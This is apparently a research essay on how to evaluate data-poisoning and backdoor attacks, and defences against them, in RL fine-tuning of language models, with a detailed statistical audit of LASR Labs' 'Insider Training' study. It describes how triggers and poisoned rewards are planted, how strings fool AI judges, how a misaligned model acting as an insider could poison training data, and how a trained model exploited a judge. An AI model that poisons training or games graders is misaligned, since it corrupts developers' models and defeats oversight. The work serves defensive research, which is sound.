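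A fixed set of attacks also isn't adapted to any particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to adapt attacks, using thirteen published defences as examples. For each one, the researchers read the defence's paper for reasons it might fail, tested those hypotheses in small experiments, then built a new attack around the weaknesses they found. They also caution that a poorly evaluated technique may still be useful, but it needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can claim that it improves robustness.

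Suppose a defence filters out training prompts with unusual wording. An attack designed before the filter existed may fail simply because its prompts are oddly worded. A fair test lets the attacker see the filter and choose poison that passes it.

Gupta and Joshi cite an example from RL in which researchers searched for strings that fooled an AI judge into accepting wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. A fresh search then found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Some of the protection was therefore specific to the old strings, though these rates don't show whether a model would discover the new ones during training.

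Adaptive testing is a lot of work for outsiders. Carlini and colleagues report that, in one analysis of defences from a 2018 conference, re-implementing them took five times as long as evaluating them. The ratio could easily be worse in RL, so a robustness paper is far more useful if it comes with code, the poisoned data (or controlled access to it) and trained checkpoints.

Carlini and colleagues expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item on their checklist, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time didn't. A paper can answer an item without fully addressing it. For example, an appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist point by point, but its entry under "State a precise threat model" mostly lists components that the defence doesn't have and leaves out the attacker's goals and capabilities.

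### Attacks that fail alone and succeed together

A study can also make an attack look weak by testing its parts separately. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two consecutive training stages. In SFT, they paired a trigger phrase with harmful answers. In the preference stage, they randomly chose pairs that contained the trigger and swapped which answer was labelled better. They then trained with DPO, or trained a reward model and ran PPO against it. They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and judged by hand how often the final models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

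| Training | Poison in SFT | Poison in the preference data | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | up to 4% | none | 0% |
| SFT, then DPO | none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | none | 2% | 100% |
| SFT, then DPO | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| SFT, then PPO | 2% | none | near 0% |
| SFT, then PPO | none | 5% | near 0% |
| SFT, then PPO | 2% | 5% | high, except in Qwen3 1.7B |

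The DPO figures come from Qwen3 1.7B. The PPO rows matter most here. After clean PPO, the SFT backdoor appeared to be gone from all four models, and poisoning the reward model alone achieved almost nothing. When the SFT backdoor was combined with a poisoned reward model, it came back in the larger models, so clean PPO must have suppressed it without erasing it. The paper contradicts itself about Qwen3 1.7B. The combined attack largely succeeds in the grid of PPO results attributed to that model, but the text describes the model as entirely resistant.

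Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion" and write that each attacker looks negligible in isolation. This holds for PPO, but an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data, at 1.5% of pairs, reached 92.8%. The gap between that and the 100% from splitting the poison could be due to the seed. The SFT and DPO poisoning rates are also percentages of different datasets, and 0.5% of the SFT refusal examples is only about 22 samples, so the totals in the table don't measure the attacker's effort.

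The strong results also depend on using the same trigger at both stages, which requires either one attacker with access to both datasets or two who coordinate. When the researchers gave Llama a different trigger at each stage, the DPO trigger still worked well. A clean reward model scored the answers at −5.23 on average with that trigger, against 1.14 without a trigger. The SFT trigger lowered the average only to 0.44. Under PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect, and the trigger from the other stage had almost none.

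A clean DPO stage between SFT and PPO largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and poisoning the reward model no longer revived it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. If the attacker in the threat model can poison more than one stage, the RL experiment should include runs that start from an already poisoned checkpoint, because runs that start clean would miss this attack.

### Random reward errors are not an attack

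Several studies corrupt rewards at random and find that RLVR copes fairly well. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, gave credit to 10% of wrong answers and withheld it from 20% of right ones. If $R^*$ is the reward an answer deserves, the average reward it gets is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=(1-0.1-0.2)\,R^*+0.1=0.7R^*+0.1.$$

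A right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers, though less strongly. Cai and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. When they adjusted the updates for the two error rates, the models did nearly as well on maths benchmarks as with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues tested random error rates of 20% and 50% and found that moderate noise delayed learning but had little effect on final performance.

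An attacker has no reason to choose errors at random. Suppose two graders each accept 5% of wrong answers at the start of training. The first accepts them at random, so a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.05 whatever the model writes. The second accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, which initially appears in 5% of wrong answers. Once the model learns to use the phrase, its wrong answers earn as much as right ones. Only the second grader's errors can therefore teach the model something the attacker wants.

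Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from 58 studies: whether the model can find an error and reproduce it matters most, and the error rate matters less. In one of the studies, stock openings easily fooled an AI judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the models didn't exploit a keyword that earned the false reward only half the time.

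Grading errors that follow a pattern can do damage even if nobody chose them to be harmful. Cai and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in which the grader wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Right answers were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones in every format, so the simple theory predicts slower learning. Instead, average accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With Cai and colleagues' corrections, it rose to 31 or 32%. But Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed in another study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested these corrections against errors that the model can learn to trigger.

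The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. "Tolerates 15% noise" would therefore be a misleading summary even for random noise, because it leaves out how the errors were grouped.

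Random flips are still worth including in a poisoning study as a comparison. If flipping 10% of the rewards at random produces an ASR of 3%, and flipping the same number chosen by an attacker produces 60%, the difference comes from the attacker's choice.

### Did the run learn anything?

The simplest sign of a failed run is that performance on the ordinary task didn't improve. Egashira and colleagues tuned the difficulty of their arithmetic problems so that clean training raised the average reward from about 0.2 to 0.9, which made a delay or a collapse easy to see. If the model has already mastered the task, a run that learned nothing looks much the same as one that worked.

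The researcher should also report how far the model drifted from its starting point, for instance as the average KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts, next to the same figure for a clean run. If the divergence is close to zero, the poison never had a chance to act. And the log should show how often the model produced the target behaviour on poisoned prompts and how often the grader rewarded it. Here are four runs with the same final ASR:

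| Invented figures, 8,000 rollouts on poisoned prompts | Clean-task accuracy | Behaviour sampled | Behaviour rewarded | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40% to 41% | 310 times | 290 times | 3% |
| Run B | 40% to 62% | never | never | 3% |
| Run C | 40% to 62% | 310 times | 4 times | 3% |
| Run D | 40% to 62% | 310 times | 290 times | 3% |

The model in run A failed at its ordinary task, so its low attack success rate (ASR) is uninformative. In run B the model never tried the behaviour, so the result holds only for models that start out equally unlikely to produce it. Run C's poisoned reward didn't work as intended. Only run D is decent evidence of resistance. The researcher should still check the advantages in that run, because a reward has no effect when every rollout in the group earns it.

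Some failures don't show up in the results. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined papers claiming that mixing SFT and RL beats the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. They traced much of the claimed advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines. To save memory, training software splits each batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before an update. One bug, in a configuration of the widely used training library DeepSpeed, meant that only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimiser. The other, in the OpenRLHF framework, incorrectly weighted answers of different lengths.

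| SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three seeds | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Answer weighting fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate framework without the bugs | 53.8 |

With correct software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 reported for the best published mixed method. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a smaller set of benchmarks, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5 respectively. One paper's SFT baseline scored about 5.5 points lower because of different settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, rather than a bug.

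If each update combines eight micro-batches and this bug drops seven of them, 100 poisoned examples have the effect of about 12 on each pass, while the reported dose stays at 100. A researcher who ran SFT with the faulty software and RL with another framework could conclude that SFT is harder to poison, even though most of the SFT poison never reached the model. Limozin and colleagues noticed that gradients were much smaller than in an independent implementation, so running one condition in a second framework is a sensible check before a large study.

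*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can tell from the training log alone whether a grader has been accepting wrong answers. Suppose the same grader is used in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and produces the same log, including all the gradients and probabilities.

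The proof applies to logs with no outside information about which answers are correct. A person who knows the subject can supply that information by reading the accepted answers, and Moya and colleagues recommend this kind of audit. In a poisoning experiment, reward can rise under both ordinary learning and a successful attack, so the researcher needs a second, trusted score that the model never trains on, or at least a hand-checked sample of accepted rollouts.

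### Correcting for judge errors

Many studies use a language model to decide whether an answer shows the attacker's behaviour. Suppose the true ASR is 2%, the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and it catches 90% of harmful ones (its sensitivity). These figures are invented. The measured ASR will be

$$0.90\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.98=0.067,$$

or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from harmless answers. With measured ASR $m$, false-positive rate $f$ and sensitivity $s$, the correction is

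$$\hat\theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02.$$

Cai and colleagues use the same formula to correct rewards during training.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because $f$ and $s$ are estimates too. A researcher gets them by running the judge on answers that people have already labelled. The standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(m)+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)+\hat\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}}{s-f},$$

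where each variance is that of a proportion, such as $f(1-f)$ divided by the number of harmless answers labelled. With 100 labelled harmful answers in each case:

| Invented figures | Harmless answers labelled | Corrected ASR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 triggered prompts | 200 | 2% ± 3.9 points |
| 10,000 triggered prompts | 200 | 2% ± 3.5 points |
| 1,000 triggered prompts | 2,000 | 2% ± 2.1 points |

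When the true attack success rate (ASR) is low, labelling more harmless answers helps much more than testing more prompts. All three intervals include zero. They describe one finished model and don't include the additional variation between training runs.

If the judge makes the same errors on clean and poisoned models, the false positives cancel when the two are compared, and the measured difference shrinks only to $s-f$ (here 0.85) times the true one. Errors that differ between the models are more dangerous for a robustness claim, because they can hide a successful attack. Suppose the poisoned model's harmful answers are subtle and the judge catches only 20% of them. A true ASR of 40% is then measured as 11%, and a correction that assumes 90% sensitivity lowers it to 7%.

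The labelled answers used to measure a judge's error rate should come from the models under test, including poisoned ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without a stored answer, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. An error rate measured before training, or copied from another paper, could therefore be badly off. A direct way to look for missed cases is to label a random sample of the answers the judge rated harmless.

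### Untested triggers, few prompts and early checkpoints

Even a perfect judge will miss behaviour that the test doesn't elicit. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know the trigger and should test it on new prompts, both in its original form and position and with the trigger reworded or moved, because a defence may block the exact phrase but not close variants. When someone else may have planted the poison, a low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary prompts is very weak evidence against a backdoor.

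The number and variety of prompts both matter. If none of 50 triggered prompts brings out the behaviour, the model's ASR could still be nearly 6%. Five hundred prompts about one topic give a tighter upper limit on ASR, but only for that topic.

Sanderson and colleagues tested the three-stage version of their attack after 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 steps of PPO. The backdoor planted in DPO clearly separated triggered from untriggered answers at the later checkpoints, so someone who had tested only the first could have underestimated the attack. If developers might release any of several checkpoints, the study should measure the ASR at all of them.

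### Sham defences, and clean runs with the defence on

Even when the attack is strong and the measurement sound, a low ASR may be due to a side effect of the defence rather than its intended mechanism. For example, a filter that deletes suspicious prompts also makes the dataset smaller. A sham defence controls for such side effects by reproducing them without the intended mechanism. The sham version of a filter deletes the same number of prompts at random, as the LASR Labs study did. The sham version of a defence that adds 500 refusal examples adds 500 unrelated examples, and the sham version of a monitor that blocks suspicious rewards blocks the same share of rewards at random.

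| Invented figures, averages over several runs | No defence | Random deletion | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data: ASR | 75% | 66% | 12% |
| Clean data: ASR | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Clean data: benchmark accuracy | 62% | 61% | 55% |

The filter lowered the ASR by 63 points, to 12%, while random deletion lowered it by 9. The 54-point difference comes from which prompts the filter deleted. If random deletion had also lowered the ASR to 12%, the filter's method of finding suspicious prompts would have contributed nothing.

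In the clean runs, benchmark accuracy fell by 7 points with the filter and by 1 with random deletion, so the filter seems to have removed useful prompts. A model that learns less from its data may also learn less of the poison. To measure how much this contributes to the low ASR, the researcher can compare the filtered model with an earlier checkpoint of the undefended run that also scores 55%. If that checkpoint already has a high ASR, reduced learning doesn't explain the filtered model's low ASR.

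Clean runs with the defence on are also the right baseline for the ASR. A defence that makes the model refuse almost everything will lower the ASR for harmful requests even if the backdoor is still there, and a test on harmless requests would show that the model refuses those too.

Conversely, a defence can restore ordinary performance while leaving the planted behaviour in place. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed grader with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct grader in one step out of ten rescued most runs that would otherwise have levelled off too low, while preventing a collapse took one step in two. In most cases, however, the models kept producing the pattern that the flawed grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If an attacker had planted that pattern, the defence would have looked successful on the accuracy curve, and only the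 ASR would have shown that the attack had worked.

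## A worked audit of one study

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues poisoned the same language model through SFT and through GRPO, then tested whether filtering the training data could stop either attack. The 2025 preprint is from LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI, and has not been peer reviewed. Its appendix gives enough detail to check several claims with simple arithmetic.

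### The design

The attacker is an insider at an AI company, either an employee or a misaligned model that the company uses to write training data or score outputs. The attack is meant to make Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT favour a target, either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom, depending on the run. The planted preference has no trigger, so it is always active. The training run's legitimate purpose is to make the model's answers shorter.

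For SFT, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Gemma wrote the answers under an instruction to love the target and be brief, and the researchers then deleted every answer that openly referred to the target. The remaining answers look like an ordinary set of short answers.

For RL, the study replaced a share of 500 Alpaca prompts with prompts that invite the model to talk about the target. One grader rewarded short answers, a second rewarded coherent ones, and a third scored answers from −1 for criticising the target to 1 for praising it. The attack therefore combines prompt poisoning with reward poisoning.

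The researchers measured the result with two sets of 50 questions. The "mentions" score is how often the model names the target when asked for its favourite animal or country. The "comparisons" score is how often it prefers the target to an alternative. Before training, Gemma scored 0% on mentions and about 20% on comparisons. The researchers counted an attack as successful if mentions passed 20% or comparisons passed 40% at any point in training.

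They then tried four filters. The first deleted 10% of the data at random. The second used GPT-5-mini as a judge to find suspicious themes and remove matching samples. The third removed samples containing unusually frequent words. The fourth (the "semantic" filter) removed samples that clustered together in meaning and were unlike a clean reference set.

Much of this study is better than usual for the field. The random deletion is a sham defence, which few poisoning studies include. Brevity is a clean main objective because it is easy to measure and unrelated to turkeys. The researchers also trained one base model with both methods and concluded that neither attack nor defence was a clear winner.

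### Did RL need less poison than SFT?

At training step 120, the RL attack had succeeded with 25% of the prompts poisoned, while the SFT attack needed 75%. Draganov and colleagues conclude that SFT requires a larger share of poison than RL. But the two attacks differed in much more than the training method:

| At step 120 | SFT attack | RL attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10,000 prompts with answers | 500 prompts |
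| Poison | Answers with no open reference to the target | Prompts about the target, plus a reward for praising it |
| Dose that succeeded | 75% (7,500 answers) | 25% (125 prompts) |
| Passes over the data | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Model outputs or answers trained on | 7,920 | 61,440 |
| Share of planned training completed | 26% | 77% |

(The last three rows follow from the batch sizes in the appendix, which gives the RL batch as 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each.)

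Most of these differences favour the RL attack. Its reward function explicitly rewarded praise, while the SFT attack relied on answers that never mentioned the target. The SFT scores were also still rising after step 120, so the SFT attack might have succeeded at a lower dose if measured later. Step 120 is an arbitrary point of comparison because an SFT step and a GRPO step use different amounts of data and different updates.

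The percentages also measure different things in SFT and RL. In SFT, every clean answer trains the model towards ordinary answers, which dilutes the poison. In RL, a clean prompt about arithmetic gives the model no occasion to mention turkeys, so every rollout gets the same score from the third grader and the prompt doesn't push the model towards or away from mentioning them.

There is some evidence for dilution in SFT. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed the same kind of SFT attack further and tested it on more models. They found that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the count. A commenter on the team's post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests that clean data counteracts a general change in behaviour but not one tied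 to a rare trigger. That would explain why studies of backdoors have found that the count matters more. *Phantom Transfer* didn't include RL, so it can't show what a 25% dose means there.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the third grader was on at the RL dose of 0%. If it was on, that run still had a poisoned reward, because even unmodified Alpaca mentions the UK in 2.2% of samples, or about 11 in 500. If it was off, moving from 0% to 25% changed both the prompts and the reward.

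Finally, the study seems to have used only one training run per dose. The appendix lists a single seed, 42, for both methods, and the paper reports no standard deviations or repeated runs. With single runs, even a perfectly matched comparison couldn't have located a threshold.

### Did the filters weaken the RL attack?

After filtering, the comparisons score fell in nearly every RL condition, but it fell about as much after random deletion. The researchers recognized that this was a problem, because deleting prompts at random leaves the poisoned share about the same and so shouldn't weaken the attack. They write that they can't rule out "randomness in the RL training".

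Their detection rates make the problem clearer. The set of prompts about the UK that they wrote themselves had 125 poisoned prompts and 375 clean ones. The counts here are approximate because the published rates are rounded:

| Filter, UK attack at 25% | Poisoned prompts removed | Clean prompts removed | Poison left in the data | Comparisons, step 120 | MMLU-Pro, step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
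| Random deletion | 9 | 41 | 26% | 31% | 38% |
| LLM judge | 9 | 11 | 24% | 14% | 40% |
| Word frequency | 14 | 4 | 23% | 31% | 57% |
| Semantic | 8 | 0 | 24% | 37% | 48% |

All four models trained on nearly the same dose, so they are close to four repeats of one experiment. Their scores on comparisons range from 14% to 37%.

All four scores are also below the 40% that counted as success, even though the undefended run had passed it. A likely reason is that the researchers chose each test dose because the attack had succeeded there in a single undefended run. If luck helped that run pass 40%, a new run will tend to score lower even if the filter has no effect. Fresh undefended runs at the chosen dose would have avoided this bias.

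The same thing happened with a second set of UK prompts, which the researchers picked from Alpaca and used at a dose of 50%. The comparison scores with the four filters were 20, 14, 24 and 27%, so none of the eight filtered UK runs reached 40% at step 120. Both runs with the LLM judge ended at 14%, slightly below the untrained model's 20%. A filter that leaves 24% or 48% of the prompts poisoned shouldn't push the score below that of the untrained model. More plausibly, the attack never took hold in those runs, as can happen in RL when early rollouts favor the opposite behavior.

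The turkey attack is a better test because the filters did change the data there. The semantic filter removed 68% of the poisoned prompts and about 1% of the clean ones, which cut the poison from 25% of the data to about 10%. The word-frequency filter removed 32% of the poisoned prompts, and the LLM judge removed 19%. The researchers report that all three consistently beat random deletion on this target, as working filters would. This is the most promising defence result in the paper, but it is based on one run per filter.

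### What the 17-point gap can show

In the UK results, random deletion ended at 31% and the LLM judge at 14%. Someone could be tempted to test that gap with the usual formula for two proportions, using the 50 questions as the sample size:

$$z=\frac{0.31-0.14}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.31\times 0.69}{50}+\dfrac{0.14\times 0.86}{50}}}=\frac{0.17}{0.082}\approx 2.1$$

This gives p = 0.04, which looks like a significant benefit from the judge. (The figure is approximate. If each of 50 questions scored 0 or 1, a score of 31% would be impossible, so the researchers presumably gave half marks or left out some answers.)

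The calculation treats the two finished models as fixed and the questions as random, so it tests only whether these models would still differ on other questions of the same kind. Another pair of models from the same two methods could give the opposite result, and *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) warns of this problem for machine learning in general.

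This is the pseudo-replication described earlier. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as whatever can receive its own treatment. Here that is the training run, so there are only two units, one per filter. The error is common in other fields too. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring, and found that only 22% replicated the right unit.

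To say something about the filter, the standard error needs a term for the between-run spread $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{0.082^2+2\sigma^2}$$

One run per filter is not enough to estimate $\sigma$. The formula gives $z = 1.96$, the usual cut-off for significance, when $\sigma$ is 2 points. If $\sigma$ is any larger, the gap is not significant. Few of the spreads measured in earlier sections were as small as 2 points.

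*Phantom Transfer* provides a rough estimate of the spread between runs for a similar attack. For 16 combinations of model and target, its tables report one result from the full poisoned dataset and one after 10% of it was randomly deleted. All the data was poisoned, so deletion didn't change the share of poison, and the two runs in each pair should differ mostly by chance. The change in the mentions score ranged from −16 to +33 points, and in four of the 16 pairs it was at least 17 points in either direction. This implies a spread of about 10 points per run, including noise from the questions. With that spread, the judge's 17-point advantage has a $z$ of only 1.2.

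The estimate has its own problems. The follow-up used a different measure and trained with SFT, which may well vary less than RL. Three of the four largest gaps also came from one model, OLMo-2, all in the same direction. The four pairs for Gemma-3, the model in *Insider Training*, differed by at most 14 points. Using only those four pairs gives a ratio of 2.2, but the cut-off rises to 2.78, so the gap still isn't significant.

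The judge and random deletion each removed about nine poisoned prompts, which is another reason to doubt that the filter deserves credit. If the judge helped, either the nine it removed were unusually potent or the clean prompts it kept mattered. The study has no evidence for either. The judge was also one of three filters, and the other two did no better than random deletion on this attack (31% and 37%), so its apparent advantage is partly due to selecting the best of three results.

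### Filters that could not have stopped the SFT attack

The researchers also report that the filters didn't stop the SFT attack, and they describe their defences as stronger against RL. However, they tested the filters on SFT data that was 100% poisoned, so any data left after filtering was still poisoned.

The filters removed between 2% and 16% of the SFT data, leaving at least 8,400 examples. By step 120, every SFT model, filtered or not, had trained on 7,920 poisoned answers without repeating any. A filter could have helped only if a few examples caused most of the effect and it removed those. The useful result is the filters' low detection rate, which could have been measured without training a model.

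*Phantom Transfer* has the same limitation in its main filter tests, which also used fully poisoned data. Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer, was the only defence in those tests that altered most of the dataset. The average mention rate was 56% after random deletion and 36% after paraphrasing, and paraphrasing gave the lower rate in 15 of the 16 matched pairs. A 20-point reduction that consistent is unlikely to be chance, so paraphrasing probably wasn't the complete failure that the team's post describes, although it didn't stop the attack. Sixteen matched pairs of single runs can support a claim about an average, although pairs that share a model or a target aren't fully independent.

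### Averaged checkpoints and unstable MMLU-Pro scores

The claim that filters weakened the RL attack rests on a chart that averages each run's scores at steps 40, 80 and 120. Averaging over steps still leaves only one run per filter, and it mixes the attack's speed with its final strength. A filter that only delayed the attack would lower the average even if the model ended up just as biased.

Averaging can hide a damaged model too. The researchers conclude from the same chart that the filters didn't affect MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But at step 120, the model trained on the Alpaca UK prompts after filtering by the LLM judge scored 19% on it, while the models trained on those prompts after the other three filters scored 47 to 53%. The LLM-judge model's low comparisons score of 14% may therefore be because it had stopped answering sensibly, rather than because the filter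 protected it from the poison.

Across the eight filtered UK runs, MMLU-Pro scores ranged from 19% to 57%. Most of those runs differed by a few dozen prompts out of 500. The attacker wasn't trying to change general ability, so this spread is another sign that the RL runs were unstable.

MMLU-Pro also matters for the attack claim, because Draganov and colleagues require a realistic attack to preserve general capabilities, since a drop on a benchmark would alert the developer. All their attacks lowered MMLU-Pro by roughly 10 to 15 points. If clean training for brevity lowers the score just as much, the developer would have no reason for suspicion. But in the follow-up, Gemma scored 43% after clean training on answers written by Gemma and 9 to 27% after poisoned training. Those runs used more data, but they suggest that the poison itself can noticeably lower the score.

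### The claims rewritten

| Claim in the study | What the data support |
|---|---|
| The RL attack is effective | In single runs at 25% poison, Gemma-3-12B-IT's preference for each target rose from about 20% to over 40%. How often this happens is unknown. |
| SFT needs more poison than RL | A covert SFT attack succeeded at 75% by step 120, and an open reward-poisoning attack at 25%. The gap can't be credited to the training method. |
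| The filters are stronger against the RL attack | On the UK attacks, no filter has been shown to beat random deletion. On turkeys, all three did so in single runs. |
| The filters fail against the SFT attack | The filters found 2 to 16% of the poison. The attack scores after filtering add little, because all the remaining data was poisoned. |
| Filters tuned on one clean dataset can misfire on another | This stands. Tuned to flag 10% of clean data, the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of a clean set of harmful requests used for safety training. |

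The last claim needs no extra training runs, because it concerns a fixed filter and a fixed dataset. More runs wouldn't help the fourth either. A filter that finds at most 16% of the poison would reduce a 75% dose only to about 72%.

About 30 new runs, all on the turkey attack, could settle the other three. Twenty would use GRPO, with five new seeds in each of four conditions: clean data and clean reward, the attack at 25% with no filter, the attack after random deletion, and the attack after the semantic filter. Random deletion should remove about 89 prompts, to match the semantic filter, and pick different ones for each seed. The study removed a fixed 10% and reused one deletion seed throughout. The researchers should score the final checkpoint of every run on several hundred questions and report the results.

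Five runs per condition would detect a 20-point difference about 80% of the time if the between-run spread is 10 points. Twenty points is a sensible target because a rise of that size was the study's criterion for success. If the spread were 15 points, each condition would need about ten runs.

The remaining ten runs would use SFT on the same 500 prompts, five with clean answers and five with a quarter of the prompts poisoned. The poisoned answers should be ones that the starting model wrote and the third grader scored highly, so that both methods reinforce the same behaviour. With five runs in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than 25 points between the SFT and RL effects, but a real gap as wide as the one between 25% and 75% poison might well be that large. The SFT runs would add little to the cost, since fine-tuning an open model on a far larger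 dataset in *Phantom Transfer* took about an hour on one GPU.

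## The experiments that a claim about RL training needs

The 30 runs proposed for the LASR Labs study suit its claims, but some other claims need fewer runs and others need far more. Researchers don't seem to have an agreed standard for poisoning experiments, so the minimums in this section are recommendations. They assume that attack success rate (ASR) varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and they are set to give about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change. An arm is a set of runs that all get the same treatment.

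| Claim | Arms | Training seeds | Model families | Doses | Most important control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack can succeed in RL | Clean RL, poisoned RL | 1 per arm for a backdoor, 5 for always-on behaviour | 1 | 1 | The same prompts with and without the trigger |
| An attack succeeds reliably | Clean RL, poisoned RL | 5 to 10 poisoned, 2 clean | Each family named in the claim | 2 | A fresh draw of poisoned samples for each seed |
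| A defence reduces an attack | Clean and poisoned RL, both with and without the defence, plus a sham defence | 5 per arm | 1, or 3 for a wider claim | 3 | The sham, and an attack adapted to the defence |
| RL is more or less vulnerable than SFT | Clean and poisoned RL, clean and poisoned SFT | 9 per arm | 3, each trained both ways | 3 | Matched poison content and clean-task progress |
| A training method is robust | Clean RL, poisoned RL under several attacks | 30 poisoned runs per attack | 3 or more, chosen to differ | The largest the attacker could manage, and one higher | A positive control with a small effect |

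Each level of evidence permits different wording:

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| One poisoned run has the backdoor and one clean run doesn't | "This attack can plant a backdoor in model M under GRPO at this dose." |
| The attack works in 5 of 5 runs | "The attack works in most runs of this setup." |
| Defended runs have a lower ASR than sham runs, in one family | "The defence lowered this attack's ASR in M by 30 points", with the interval |
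| RL has the larger increase in ASR in all three families | "RL was more vulnerable than SFT to this attack in these three families." |
| None of 30 runs per attack is compromised | "Each of these attacks compromises fewer than 10% of runs, averaged over these families." |
| No attack works, in fewer runs than that | "The attacks we tried failed in all of our runs", with the number of runs and the upper limit |

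A claim that an attack works "reliably" should include a number. If an attack works in all of $n$ runs, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. That is 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten, so at least five runs are needed to support a claim that the attack works most of the time.

Comparing RL with SFT takes more runs than testing a defence because the researcher must subtract a clean baseline from each method's ASR. The comparison includes noise from four arms instead of two, which doubles the number of runs needed to detect the same gap.

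For the robustness claim, a researcher could do ten of the 30 runs in each of three families. If no runs are compromised, the upper limit on the compromise rate is 9.5% for the average over the three families, but 26% for any one of them. With three attacks, the claim takes 90 poisoned runs, so few groups will be able to make it.

The 10-point SD is a rough guess. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) is one of the few papers that report SDs for the ASR. It poisoned policies for a simulated hopping robot under 16 combinations of dose and attack setting, with five training seeds each. The SDs ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 points, with a median of about 6. At 17.9 points, detecting a 20-point fall would take about 13 runs per arm instead of five. Those policies were trained from random starting values, so the SD could be different for a pretrained model.

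The same experiments support testing several doses. At one attack setting, the ASR was 89% with 0.5% of the data poisoned but only 55% with 2%. A researcher who tested only the highest dose, expecting it to be the hardest for the defence, would have missed the more successful attack at 0.5%.

### The arms and what to compare

In a study of a defence, five comparisons matter:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
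|---|---|
| Poisoned RL and clean RL | The effect of the poison |
| Poisoned RL and poisoned RL with the sham | Side effects, such as having less data |
| Poisoned RL with the sham and with the defence | The effect of the defence's own mechanism |
| Poisoned and clean RL, both with the defence | How much of the attack is left |
| Clean RL with and without the defence | What the defence costs when nobody attacks |

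The last comparison concerns benchmark accuracy as well as ASR. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations over three training seeds for their SFT runs, mostly between 1 and 3 points but as high as 6.9 on coding. With five runs per arm, a 2-point drop in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos call repeated seeds "the control condition rather than an additional experiment". In their study, training variance was about twice sampling variance.

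*Backdoors in RLVR* includes another useful arm, in which the model trains on the poisoned prompts alone. If this doesn't produce the behaviour, the attack or the pipeline probably doesn't work, and the researcher can learn that before starting the longer runs. One such run per family is enough.

A comparison with SFT adds a clean and a poisoned SFT arm for every model.

### Later clean training

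To show that a backdoor persists, an experiment must train both the poisoned models and clean-trained ones further on clean data. Results so far conflict on whether backdoors survive further training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned 5% of a tool-using agent's supervised fine-tuning data, then trained the agent with GRPO on task outcomes. Task success rose by about 10 points, while the attack success rate stayed near 99.7%.

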